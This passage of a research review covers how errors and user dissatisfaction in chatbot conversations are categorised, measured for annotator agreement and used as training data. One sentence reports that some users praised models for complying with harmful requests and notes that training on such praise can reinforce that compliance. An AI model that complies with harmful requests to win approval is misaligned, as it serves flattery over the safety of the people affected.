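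*Beyond Fluent Responses* took its English, Polish and Spanish conversations from this dataset to test how well programs can detect dissatisfaction from users' next messages. The study used the text of the conversations and whether the user had marked each response as dissatisfying. It didn't use the categories, explanations or severity ratings, so a response that left someone "a little dissatisfied" counted the same as one rated 10.

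The study also excluded 50 of the 157 English conversations because they ended right after the disappointing response, leaving no message to analyse. These exclusions probably affected some kinds of complaint more than others, since Kim and colleagues found that users often gave up after a refusal, an ethical problem or a response whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The category labels could have shown which complaints were excluded.

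The remaining 107 English conversations contained 824 user messages, and 147 of those messages (17.8%) followed a response marked as dissatisfying. The study scored each program by its average precision, roughly the share of its warnings that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

| Program | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on the data | ChatGPT's response only | 32.0% |
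| Same model | User's next message only | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.1 without training | User's next message only | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.1 without training | ChatGPT's response and the next message | 19.9% |
| Program that looks for unusual messages | User's next message only | 20.0% |
| Same program | User's next message and the one before it | 32.8% |

The trained model did almost as well with the response alone as with the user's reaction to it. The program that looks for unusual messages did considerably better when it also had the user's previous message, which made a short reply such as "SHORTER" easier to interpret. This benefit was not consistent in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, but those samples were small, with only six conversations in Spanish.

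Some of the programs' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments. The study treated every unmarked response as satisfactory, but Kim and colleagues required participants to mark only one response per conversation. If a participant found three responses disappointing but marked only one, a program that detected the other two would be scored as wrong on both.

The explanations could also have helped with messages that don't look like complaints. One user who was collecting unusual uses for a brick wrote "10 more", received ten and then wrote "5 more". The messages alone don't show whether the ten ideas were dull, impractical or repetitive, but the user had marked them as dissatisfying and been asked on the form to explain why.

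## Error categories derived from theory and from written comments

Kim and colleagues took their seven categories from research papers. Researchers can also derive categories from a theory of conversation, or from comments that people have written about faulty responses. Ryuichiro Higashinaka, then at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, and colleagues tried both approaches on the same chatbot in 2015 and combined the two lists into a third in 2021. Their categories describe errors that outsiders find in a chatbot's messages, not the reasons users give for low ratings. But the same annotators applied all three lists to the same messages, so the results show how much agreement between annotators can depend on the list.

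### Grice's maxims as error types

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and described four maxims that they follow:

- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, but no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015) turned violations of these maxims into error types. They collected 1,146 Japanese conversations between 116 people and a text chatbot from NTT Docomo, a mobile phone company. Annotators marked breakdowns, the researchers' term for messages that made the conversation hard to continue.

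The researchers distinguished four scopes, according to what a reader has to look at to recognise the error: the chatbot's message alone, the user's previous message as well, the wider conversation, or the world outside it. They applied the four maxims only to the two middle scopes, which gave eight error types. The other eight, such as grammatical errors and insults, came from reading the conversations and the annotators' comments. The usual description of the list, as the four maxims crossed with all four scopes minus the combinations that make no sense, is therefore inaccurate.

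To test the list, three people labelled each of 580 faulty messages with a single error type. They could read earlier annotators' comments on the messages, but their agreement (kappa) was still only 0.239 for the types and 0.400 for the four scopes.

The error types based on Grice's maxims caused most of the difficulty in classifying errors. Higashinaka and colleagues give an example of irrelevance in which a user asked about the chatbot's hobby and it replied, "When was your last trip?" A reader could equally say that the chatbot had not understood the question, had left out the answer or had an unclear intention, and each of these was a separate type corresponding to a different maxim. Earlier researchers had used the maxims successfully for a flight reservation system, perhaps because a fixed task makes it clearer which information is relevant.

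Merging the eight Gricean types into one "cooperativeness error" raised kappa to 0.358. But those types had received 72% of the labels, so a developer would learn little about most of the errors from the merged category.

### Grouping 1,511 comments

In *Fatal or not?*, Higashinaka, Mizukami and colleagues (2015) started from comments instead. Twenty-four dialogue researchers and collaborators read 100 conversations with the same chatbot and could explain in a comment what had caused each breakdown. They wrote 1,511 comments on the most serious breakdowns.

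A program then grouped the comments by the words they contained, ignoring word order. It put each comment either with others that used similar words or in a new group, and repeated this 10,000 times, moving comments as the groups changed. The method is called the Chinese restaurant process because each comment is like a customer who can join an occupied table or sit at an empty one. With this method, nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance.

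The program found 17 groups. The researchers named them after looking at their typical words and reading the comments, so people still decided what each category meant. These are six of the groups:

| Name given to the group | Comments | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| General quality | 259 | dialogue, well-formed, consideration |
| Not understandable | 194 | understand, meaning, what |
| Ignore user question | 134 | answer, question, respond |
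| Analysis failure | 100 | analysis, recognition, related |
| Repetition | 77 | say, add, tired |
| Social error | 4 | none |

Grouping comments by their wording can separate those about the same fault. When a user asked whether the chatbot knew which film would be on television on Friday night, it answered, "Yes, yes." One comment was that the chatbot hadn't named a film, another was that it hadn't answered the question, and another was that the conversation was not valid. These comments share few words, so they could easily have ended up in three groups.

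The categories also depend on who writes the comments and how severe the failures are. A chatbot developer might diagnose an "analysis failure", whereas an ordinary user would probably just say that the chatbot didn't understand. When Higashinaka and colleagues added 1,818 comments on milder breakdowns, they found similar groups plus several new ones, mostly about missing elements such as a topic or a piece of information. A form that asks for comments only after the lowest ratings could miss such complaints.

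### Violations of form and of content

*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) fits the types from both lists into the four scopes, renaming, merging or splitting them where necessary. It also separates violations of form from violations of content. A message violates form if it breaks a basic convention of conversation, such as using grammatical sentences, answering questions or staying on topic. It violates content if it follows these conventions but still goes wrong.

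| Scope | Violations of form | Violations of content |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | Uninterpretable; grammatical error | Semantic error; wrong information |
| Response to the user's last message | Ignore question; ignore request; ignore proposal; ignore greeting | Ignore expectation |
| Wider conversation | Unclear intention; topic transition error; lack of information | Self-contradiction; contradiction; repetition |
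| Society | Lack of sociality | Lack of common sense |

For example, a user asked which prefecture Yokosuka is in, and the chatbot said it was moving to Yokosuka. The reply doesn't name a prefecture, so it violates form ("ignore question"). Another user asked whether the chatbot had favourite sweets, and it answered "Yes." This has the form of an answer, but the user presumably wanted to know which sweets, so it violates content ("ignore expectation"). Annotators can check whether a reply names a prefecture without deciding which of Grice's maxims it violates.

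Other messages are still hard to classify. After a user said it was scary to get used to death, the chatbot asked whether they had fallen off a Tetrapod, a concrete block used in sea defences. The user said no, and the chatbot replied, "Watermelons don't grow on trees." Some annotators chose "topic transition error" because the chatbot suddenly brought up watermelons. Others chose "unclear intention", probably because they sensed a connection between death and growing trees but couldn't see the point of the remark. Both types are violations of form in the wider conversation, so the new structure doesn't help annotators choose between them.

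The category names can also mislead. The Lisbon plan without prices fits "ignore expectation" better than "lack of information", because it looks like an answer to the request but lacks something the user needed. Despite its name, "lack of information" mainly covers messages with missing parts, such as "I like" without an object.

### How the 2021 test measured agreement

Higashinaka and colleagues had 400 conversations with three chatbots, including the one from NTT Docomo. They used 240 to design the combined list and another 80 to test it. The test conversations contained 599 messages that at least half of 30 earlier annotators had found problematic. Two experts in language annotation and ten crowd workers labelled these messages using each of the three lists, and could choose several types per message.

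Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators, and the researchers devised a weighted version that also allows several labels. The formula stays the same, but they work out observed agreement (here called Pa) and chance agreement (Pe) in four steps:

1. Give each annotator one point per message and divide it equally among the types they chose.
2. For each pair of annotators, multiply their points for each type and add up the results. Divide this by the average of the two annotators' sums of squared points. The result is 1 if they chose the same types and 0 if they had none in common. With more than two annotators, add up the top and bottom of this fraction over all pairs before dividing.
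3. Average the results over all messages to get Pa.
4. Work out each type's share of all the points that annotators gave. Square these shares and add them up to get Pe.

Here is an invented example with two annotators and four messages.

| Message | Annotator A | Annotator B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignore question | Ignore question | 1 |
| 2 | Ignore question and unclear intention | Ignore question | 0.667 |
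| 3 | Unclear intention | Unclear intention | 1 |
| 4 | Unclear intention | Ignore question | 0 |

For message 2, A gives half a point to each type and B gives a whole point to "ignore question". Multiplying A's points by B's for each type and adding the results gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A's squared points add up to 0.5 and B's to 1, which average 0.75, so their agreement on this message is 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.667. The average agreement over the four messages (Pa) is also 0.667. "Ignore question" gets 4.5 of the eight points and "unclear intention" gets 3.5, so Pe is 0.5625² + 0.4375², or 0.508. Kappa is therefore 0.159 / 0.492, or about 0.32.

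This formula doesn't correct enough for chance agreement when annotators choose several types. If two people each picked two of ten types at random for every message, the formula would give about 0.11 instead of 0, because step 2 adjusts for divided points but step 4 doesn't. A list that led people to choose more types could therefore look slightly more reliable than it was. The paper doesn't report how many types annotators chose with each list.

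### Why the combined list did better

| List | Types | Kappa, two experts | Kappa, ten crowd workers | Messages on which at least five crowd workers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 16 | 0.186 | 0.206 | 126 of 599 |
| Comments | 13 | 0.362 | 0.427 | 347 of 599 |
| Combination | 17 | 0.567 | 0.488 | 507 of 599 |

The combined list produced the highest agreement even though it had the most error types, so its advantage did not come from offering fewer choices. But the size of the advantage is uncertain. Kappa was 0.205 higher than with the comment-based list for the experts, but only 0.061 higher for the crowd workers. There were only two experts, so their result depends heavily on their individual habits. Practice could also have raised agreement on whichever list the annotators used last, and the paper doesn't give the order.

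For this test, the researchers cut the comment-based list from 17 types to 13. They removed "general quality", "analysis failure" and "mismatch in conversation", which they considered too hard to apply, and merged two similar types. The three removed types had come from a quarter of the original comments. Agreement would probably have been lower with all 17 types.

The researchers also designed and tested the combined list on conversations with the same three chatbots. "Wrong information" made up 56.5% of one chatbot's errors, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% for the others. Higashinaka and colleagues found that adding this error type greatly improved agreement on messages that annotators had previously put in several categories. The combined list may therefore have done well partly because it had a category for one chatbot's main fault, and the gain could be smaller for other chatbots.

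### Why categories from comments age

Categories based on comments describe faults that people have noticed and described, so annotators can recognise them fairly easily. But comments can't cover mistakes that a chatbot doesn't make. All the comments in 2015 were about the NTT Docomo chatbot, one of the two that rarely gave wrong information in the 2021 test. The comment-based list had no category for false facts.

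That soon became a serious gap. In 2021 the researchers labelled ten conversations with each of two newer chatbots based on neural networks. "Wrong information" accounted for 30.0% and 18.1% of their errors. "Ignore question", which had made up between 17.7% and 24.4% of the older chatbots' errors, fell to 1.4% and 3.6%. Twenty conversations are too few to give precise shares, but the common errors had clearly changed. Both newer chatbots came before ChatGPT and similar assistants.

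A theory can cover errors that nobody has seen yet, if researchers don't narrow it to fit their data. Grice's maxim of quality covers false statements of every kind, but the 2015 theory-based list applied it only to contradictions and replies that misjudged what the user had said. The maxim of quantity covers both too little information and too much. The theory-based list included both, but the combined list kept only "lack of information" and "repetition". The omission hardly mattered for chatbots that replied with one short sentence, but it leaves out a common complaint about current assistants, that their responses are too long.

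### A shorter list for other conversations

Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, tried the combined list on 1,200 English conversations from six datasets. The conversations included bookings, small talk and discussions of Wikipedia topics, and in four of the datasets both speakers were human. The researchers found only 79 errors, and cut the list from 17 types to ten:

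- They dropped "uninterpretable", "grammatical error", "semantic error" and "lack of information".
- They merged "ignore proposal" with "ignore request", "ignore greeting" with "lack of sociality", and "repetition" with "self-contradiction".
- They dropped "contradiction" because they thought that other types covered it.
- They broadened "wrong information" to include any factual error.
- They added "attribute error" for cases where the system gets a detail of the request wrong, such as the date of a booking.

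"Lack of information" made up 13.0% and 10.6% of the errors of two of the three older chatbots, although Petrak and colleagues say they dropped it partly because it was rare in the 2021 data. They also changed the meaning of "unclear intention", so its counts are not comparable between the two lists. In the 2021 list it means that the reader can't tell why the chatbot said something, while in the revised list it means that the chatbot seems not to have grasped what the user wanted.

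To test the revised list, nine language-technology experts labelled 600 conversations. Two of them labelled each conversation, as did the researchers. Half of the conversations contained a user's reply that resembled a known reaction to an error, and the other half came from the remaining conversations. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Conversations | Revised list | 2021 list |
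|---|---|---|
| Between people, with such a reply | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Between people, others | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| With a chatbot, with such a reply | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| With a chatbot, others | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The revised list did better in every row, but only one gain was larger than 0.02. The comparison is also indirect. The researchers converted the new labels back to the 2021 list and asked annotators to choose again only where the revised list merged types, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would have used the dropped types.

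The kind of conversation affected agreement much more than the list did. Petrak and colleagues explain that people tell a chatbot bluntly that it is wrong but object politely to each other, which makes errors in human conversations harder to spot. Annotators in this test had to find the errors as well as name them, whereas those in the 2021 test knew that every message was faulty. A low alpha here may therefore mean that the annotators disagreed about whether there was an error.

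The drop in alpha from 0.91 to 0.40 for chatbots is misleading, because almost all of it comes from one dataset with few errors. Each figure is the average of two datasets. For small talk, where errors were common, alpha fell only from 0.81 to 0.80. For restaurant bookings it fell from 1.0 to −0.01, but the researchers had found only seven errors in 195 of these conversations.

### Lists for current assistants

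*ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) extends the 2021 list to assistants based on large language models, adding nine error types for assistants that carry out tasks. These include failing to perform the task, failing to recognise a request that the assistant can't handle, redundancy and lack of brevity. The last two restore the part of Grice's maxim of quantity that was mostly missing from the 2021 list.

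Mayr and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the extended list of error types to 2,200 faulty Japanese messages that human annotators had already labelled. It chose exactly the same types as the annotators for 18.8% of the messages, and at least one of the same types for 53.4%. Part of the mismatch arose because the annotators could give only one label for certain errors, while GPT-4o had to list every type that applied. The annotators had also used an older list without the nine additions, so the test can't show whether the additions work.

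Grice's maxims are also back in use, as separate yes-or-no labels. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether responses to questions from Reddit followed each maxim. Two people checked its labels for 150 responses. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.80 for relation to 0.95 for quality, on a measure that doesn't correct for chance. Separate labels avoid the main difficulty from 2015, since annotators don't have to decide which maxim a bad response violates most. But checking an existing label is easier than choosing one, so these figures don't show that the maxims are more reliable than in the earlier tests.

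Adding types by hand works only after someone has noticed a new kind of error. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, trained a program to group conversations with similar errors, including kinds it had not seen before, and had a language model define the new groups. On a synthetic dataset, the program correctly classified 22–34% of errors whose types the researchers had left out of its training, compared with 10–12% for random guessing. The researchers still had to tell it the total number of types, which nobody knows in advance for a real assistant. The overlapping types "ignore request" and "ignore expectation" were also still hard to tell apart, because both describe a failure to do what the user asked.

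Annotators can also report error types missing from a list as they work. Under the guidelines for *REPA* (2025), a dataset of Russian chatbot responses, annotators compare two responses on each error type listed in a table and leave a comment if they notice an error the table doesn't include.

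## Reasons read from users' own replies

A user who gets a Lisbon travel plan without prices may not fill in a feedback form, but might well type "How much is the hotel?" Researchers can collect such replies from ordinary conversations without interrupting users, then label them by hand or with a language model. This method misses disappointed users who don't say so. The replies are also more reliable evidence of what users did about a poor response than of what was wrong with it.

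### Two lists for an Alexa chatbot

*Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021) separates users' reactions from the chatbot's errors. The paper examines Chirpy Cardinal, a voice chatbot that Amazon's Alexa customers in the United States could talk to between December 2019 and June 2020. The analysis covers only the part in which a small language model, GPT-2-medium, chatted about things like food, family and weekend plans. One list in the paper describes eight ways users expressed dissatisfaction.

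| Type of dissatisfaction | Example | Estimated share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "end the conversation please" | 3.68% |
| Clarification | "what do you mean" | 2.28% |
| Offensive | Obscene or abusive language | 1.54% |
| Negative navigation | "change the subject" | 0.59% |
| Criticism | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% |
| Misheard | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% |
| Privacy | "none of your business" | 0.11% |
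| Repetition | "you already said that" | 0.03% |

A program estimated these shares by comparing each reply with 3,240 that one annotator had labelled. It classed 11.56% of replies as dissatisfied in some way. This is more than the sum of the eight shares because the program tested for "any dissatisfaction" separately and could flag a reply without identifying the type. "Stop" is also an uncertain sign of dissatisfaction, because every user eventually ends the conversation.

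The other list contains seven errors: repeating itself, asking for information the user has already given, being unclear, hallucinating (for example, responding to something the user never said), ignoring the user, making a logical error and being insulting.

To compare the lists, See and Manning drew 100 random exchanges as a control set and another 100 for each type of dissatisfaction, 900 in total. An annotator looked for errors in the chatbot's messages without seeing how users had replied, so a complaint could not influence the judgement. In the control set, 53 of the 100 messages contained an error, but users openly expressed dissatisfaction in their next reply to only eight of those 53. Some users instead helpfully explained things to the chatbot, such as what it means to clean a room.

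Users of text assistants can also be dissatisfied without saying so. PersTurnBench participants rarely complained while they were planning, even about responses they later gave low scores.

Some users also complained when the annotator had found nothing wrong, as in 28% of the complaints about repetition. See and Manning suggest that these users may have meant something from an earlier part of the conversation, which the annotator did not see, or something another Alexa chatbot had said. Complaints about privacy had the weakest link to errors. Some users responded to questions that are ordinary between strangers, such as "What are you up to today?", by asking whether the chatbot was spying on them.

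A developer who had only the list of complaints would therefore have missed 45 of the 53 errors, and most objections to personal questions would not have appeared in the list of errors. Even when users complain after an error, they may not mention the error itself. Repetition by the chatbot made six of the eight types of dissatisfaction more likely, including offensive language and requests to stop. Counting only replies like "you already said that" would therefore give the false impression that repetition bothered hardly anyone.

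A second annotator labelled 122 of the exchanges. See and Manning measured agreement with Scott's pi, which works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from both annotators' labels combined.

| Problem | Share of the control set | Agreement on all 122 | Agreement where the user was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| User unclear | 22% | 0.70 | – |
| Chatbot repetitive | 6% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot unclear | 12% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
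| Redundant question | 12% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Hallucination | 17% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Ignores the user | 20% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Insulting | 1% | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Logical error | 15% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Any error | 53% | 0.45 | 0.68 |

It is hard to judge whether a chatbot has ignored a user whose message is unclear. Agreement about ignoring fell to −0.13 on exchanges where at least one annotator found the user unclear. The figure of 53 errors therefore depends partly on one annotator's standards, especially for logical errors. See and Manning give no agreement figures for the eight types of dissatisfaction, so we can't tell from their study whether complaints are easier to label than errors.

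### What users do after a poor response

Petrak and colleagues sorted users' replies to errors into five types. Users carried on as if nothing had happened, repeated or rephrased their request, pointed out the error and corrected it, pointed it out without details, or asked for clarification. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) adapts this list for conversations in which nobody has marked the errors. It drops the first type, because nobody can tell that a user ignored an error without knowing where the errors are, and adds praise.

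These types describe what the user did. In this invented example, the user could have sent any of five replies to the Lisbon plan, and the problem each time would have been the missing prices.

| User's next message | Type of reply |
|---|---|
| "I need a three-day trip for 600 euros in total" | Repeats or rephrases |
| "You left out the prices. Please add them" | Objects with a correction |
| "This is no use to me" | Objects without details |
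| "Does that include the hotel?" | Asks for clarification |
| "OK, what should I pack?" | Carries on |

Different faults can also get the same label. "That's wrong" is labeled the same way whether the assistant planned a trip to the wrong city or sent the user to a closed museum. A developer therefore can't learn what to fix from a count of reply types, but can use it to estimate how many replies are likely to contain that information.

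Users rarely corrected errors in the data from Petrak and colleagues. After 188 errors, users asked for clarification 76 times, carried on 50 times, objected without details 41 times, corrected the error 17 times and rephrased their request four times. Most of these errors came from conversations that the researchers had picked because a user's reply resembled a known reaction to an error. In the remaining conversations, users carried on after 42 of 58 errors. That share is probably too high for conversations in general, because the selection had already removed many obvious complaints.

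Rephrasing was much more common in the 223 English conversations with various language models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the conversations: 37 rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 corrections, 13 objections without details and 9 cases of praise. Many of the errors in the earlier study came from a 2019 small-talk chatbot, and someone making small talk has little reason to repeat a request, unlike someone who needs working code.

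People can label these actions fairly consistently when the user is talking to a current assistant. A second annotator agreed with Don-Yehiya and colleagues on which replies contained feedback (kappa 0.65) and chose the same type for 79% of the cases both had spotted. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same types plus a "no feedback" option and reached a kappa of 0.60. When a reply fitted several types, they chose one using a fixed order that put corrections first. Unlike in Beesetty's study, the order made almost no difference, because only five of about 440 messages fitted more than one type.

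Agreement was lower in the study by Petrak and colleagues, where alpha for the type of reply was 0.40 to 0.48 in conversations with chatbots and close to zero in conversations between people. When annotators disagreed about whether there was an error, they also disagreed about the type of reply.

Requests for clarification are especially hard to tell from ordinary curiosity. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who said they wanted to know how the assistant worked, got a short explanation and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" A language model labelled this as feedback about missing information, but the researchers considered it a new question.

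### Criteria learned from thumbs up and thumbs down

Other researchers have had a language model write the categories. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called SPUR, short for Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics. Microsoft, which used it on its Copilot assistant, describes three steps:

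1. A language model reads conversations that users have rated and extracts the feedback in their messages.
2. It summarises the common patterns as a list of criteria, known as a rubric.
3. It uses the criteria to estimate how satisfied users were in new conversations.

According to *RUBICON Rubric Based Evaluation of Domain Specific Human AI Conversations* (2024), SPUR learns signs of satisfaction from conversations that got a thumbs up and signs of dissatisfaction from those that got a thumbs down. Its criteria, like Higashinaka's comment-based categories, come from what people wrote. But Higashinaka's commenters were explaining what had gone wrong, whereas Copilot's users were just trying to get an answer. A thumbs down can confirm that a phrase tends to appear in disappointing conversations, but not that the model has correctly identified why the user was disappointed.

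*WildFeedback* adopted SPUR's criteria with small changes and used GPT-4 to apply them to 148,715 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Four expert annotators also labelled 50 of the conversations, and the published breakdown of dissatisfaction comes from their labels. The paper gives only percentages, so the counts below are calculated from an assumed total of 415 labels, which fits all the percentages.

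| Criterion | Share of labels | Labels | What the definition describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 50.36% | 209 | An action: the user asks for changes or keeps asking similar questions |
| Factual error | 18.55% | 77 | A fault that the user points out |
| Negative feedback | 9.64% | 40 | An action: the user expresses annoyance |
| Style | 6.99% | 29 | A fault: the format, tone or length doesn't suit the user |
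| Insufficient detail | 5.54% | 23 | A fault: the user wants more specific or useful information |
| Unrealistic expectation | 4.82% | 20 | A judgement about the user |
| Ignored | 3.86% | 16 | A fault: the response did not address the request |
| No engagement | 0.24% | 1 | An action: the user doesn't answer the assistant's questions |

A ninth criterion, a decline in quality compared with other tools, doesn't appear in the breakdown.

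The 5.54% for "insufficient detail" is therefore a share of the labels, not of the users or the dissatisfied replies. At least two annotators read each conversation, so the 23 labels may come from about a dozen replies.

The larger problem is that half the labels name an action rather than a reason. "Please add prices" is a request for revision, and the reason for it is insufficient detail. GPT-4's instructions were to give every label that applied, and if the annotators always did the same, the 23 counted under insufficient detail would include such replies. But an annotator could easily choose "revision", the obvious label, and stop there. Revision labels were nine times as common as detail labels, so if one in nine marked a reply that also complained about detail but didn't get the detail label, the true count for detail would be double.

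Kim and colleagues, whose participants also used ChatGPT, found that about 20% of the reasons participants ticked concerned depth and originality. Their form had no option for "I asked for changes", so participants had to say what they had wanted changed. The result therefore doesn't mean that WildChat's users cared less about detail.

It is easy to mistake what a user did for the reason they were dissatisfied, as the discussion in *WildFeedback* does. The paper defines "no engagement" as a user not responding, but interprets the low figure to mean that users rarely complained about the model's lack of engagement. It also treats "negative feedback" as dissatisfaction with the tone or quality of the interaction, although a user can be annoyed about anything.

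Recording the user's action and the reason for it in separate fields would solve this problem. An annotator would enter "asked for revision" in the first field and "insufficient detail" in the second, or "not stated" in the second if the user only wrote "try again". The share of "not stated" entries would also show how often replies don't explain what was wrong, which is not visible in a single list.

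The annotators agreed only moderately on whether a message expressed dissatisfaction, with a kappa of 0.54. GPT-4's agreement with their final labels was almost as high, at 0.50, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. *WildFeedback* reports no agreement figures for the individual criteria, so the breakdown could differ with other annotators.

How much feedback researchers find also depends on what they count. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of the WildChat conversations. Liu and colleagues read 34 of these conversations, chosen at random, and found feedback in 30 of the users' 34 second messages. The small sample and the many signs GPT-4 misses may explain some of the difference, but Liu and colleagues also counted it as negative feedback whenever a user rephrased a request or asked for missing information.

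These counts miss users who leave without replying. Liu and colleagues found that refusals were about as common before negative feedback as before other messages. This could mean that refusals don't bother people much, or that the people they bother leave. Kim and colleagues found that users often gave up after a refusal.

### Complaints as training data

Developers want to train models on these replies because users produce them for free. The simplest approach trains a model to imitate responses that users praised and avoid those they criticised, whatever the reason. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on praised responses, and its answers beat the untrained model's in 78% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Training on randomly chosen responses gave 75%, so most of the gain came from training on conversations, whether or not users had praised the responses. Adding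 responses that users had objected to raised the figure from 78% to 79%.

Training a model on users' praise can also reinforce harmful behavior. Liu and colleagues noticed that some users praised a model for complying with harmful requests, often to encourage it to continue.

They also tested whether it helps to use what the complaint says. They took user requests whose responses had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write a better response to each. In one version they gave it only the request, and in the other they added the original response and the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new responses and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder ones from WildBench.

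| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Vicuna trained with complaints scored below the 26.0 it had on WildBench before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. For example, if someone asks for a plan for a trip to Lisbon and only later mentions a budget, a model trained on the corrected plan learns to assume a budget that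 wasn't in the request.

Some of the harm may also have come from messages wrongly flagged as complaints. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints, and in conversations they had labelled themselves, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

*WildFeedback* had better results. GPT-4 summarised what each user wanted, such as shorter answers, and wrote a new response to match. Training on these responses raised the win rate of a small model, Phi 3, on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 15.4% to 32.4%. But UltraFeedback, a standard dataset that involved no complaints, raised it to 30.5%. UltraFeedback also did slightly better than *WildFeedback* on two of four measures for another model, Qwen 2, when GPT-4 wrote the responses. *WildFeedback*'s advantage was clearer on requests from conversations in which users had complained, where a Llama 3 model trained on it beat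 one trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users' complaints look useless partly because the models used as judges are poor at the task. They asked models to revise 1,000 responses from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. In the cases where only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model asked to choose the better revision picked the corrected one only 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

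Predictably, a model does what a complaint asks more often when it can read the complaint. The real conversations are also weak evidence against the judge, because the same Gemini model decided which revisions fixed the problem, and its decisions matched a person's with a kappa of only 0.24. The evidence is stronger for responses in which the researchers planted errors. Kappa was 0.81 for these, and the judge still failed to choose the corrected response in 45% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash. *WildFeedback* found a similar weakness in GPT-4, which often preferred a model's default answer until it received the user's wishes as a checklist.

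The 2026 experiment tested revisions but did not train a model on them, so it doesn't overturn the poor WildBench results. It does offer one way to improve the training data, which is to check whether each complaint would apply to everyone who made the same request. A model made this check before the test and found that only 47.9% of complaints would. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a condition, and the first recipe may have had nothing wrong with it. Labelling that recipe a failure would make the assistant look worse than it was, and training on the vegan version would teach the model to give other users a recipe they hadn't asked for.

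## Reasons written or sorted by a language model

Language models can sort the reasons people wrote, or write reasons for people who gave none. Both methods produce a table of reasons with percentages, but only the first is based on what people said about their own dissatisfaction.

### Sorting what people wrote

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI responses about issues such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Each participant read four responses and rated their agreement with seven statements about each, such as "I approve of this AI response". They also had to write at least 60 characters on what they liked or disliked about each response, which produced 29,736 explanations.

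The researchers counted a response as disliked if its average rating from the participant was 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Just over 2,400 responses, or 8%, met this threshold. The researchers gave GPT-5 a random sample of 200 explanations of dislikes and asked for 10 to 20 common reasons. They did this three times, then merged the results by hand into 22 reasons with descriptions.

A smaller model then read each explanation and marked every reason on the list as true or false. The researchers didn't show it the AI response, so that it would record only the faults participants had mentioned. The table shows the most common reasons and one that was especially common for balanced responses.

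| Reason for disliking | Ordinary responses | Responses written to argue one side | Balanced responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Ignored the user's view or context | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Took a position instead of analysing neutrally | 24% | 27% | 22% |
| Inappropriate tone | 17% | 13% | 19% |
| Ignored important real-world context | 17% | 15% | 22% |
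| Unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |

Coding each reason separately avoids having to choose a primary one, but the model may have marked too many as true. For disliked ordinary responses, the percentages for all 22 reasons add up to 311, or about three reasons per explanation. A similar list of 25 reasons for liking a response gives almost five per explanation, and the model marked 82% of explanations as praising clear or concise language. These figures seem high for texts that could be as short as a sentence. Overlap between reasons explains part of it, since a complaint that a response took sides could count as "one-sided", "took a position" and "cherry-picking".

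The 45% for balanced responses also needs checking, because these responses gave each side a paragraph of about the same length. Participants may still have found them slanted, or the model may have put other objections in this category. One participant disliked a balanced response about school vouchers for the opposite reason, writing "There are not two sides of this coin". Participants disliked only 4% of balanced responses, so the column covers roughly 150 explanations, which someone could read in an afternoon.

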